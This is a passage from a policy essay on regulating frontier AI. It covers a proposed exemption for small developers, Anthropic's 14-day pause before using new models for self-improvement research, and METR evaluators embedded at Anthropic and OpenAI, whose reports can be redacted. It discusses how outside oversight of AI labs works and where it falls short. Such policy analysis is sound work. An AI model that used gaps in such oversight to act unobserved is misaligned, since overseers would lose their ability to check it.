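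Exempting small developers could also leave dangerous models unregulated. If training costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $125 million in two years, and its developer could then qualify for the exemption. Legislators would have to either lower the threshold, which would strengthen Sacks's objection, or leave some dangerous models outside the law.

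Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait than the one Amodei wants Congress to require. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future ones. It has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of self-improving models would bring AI to a critical level, as he supposes, 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. A company that waits alone risks losing its lead, which is a good argument for a law that also binds its competitors.

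Outsiders can enforce a waiting period only if they can see what a company does with its unreleased models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has made agreements with METR and three other organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) states that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. METR has already produced one report on Anthropic's research, though the public version was heavily redacted. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

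Amodei likens these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds and is there at Anthropic's invitation. The Interstate Commerce Commission had similarly limited authority until it gained power over rates in 1906.
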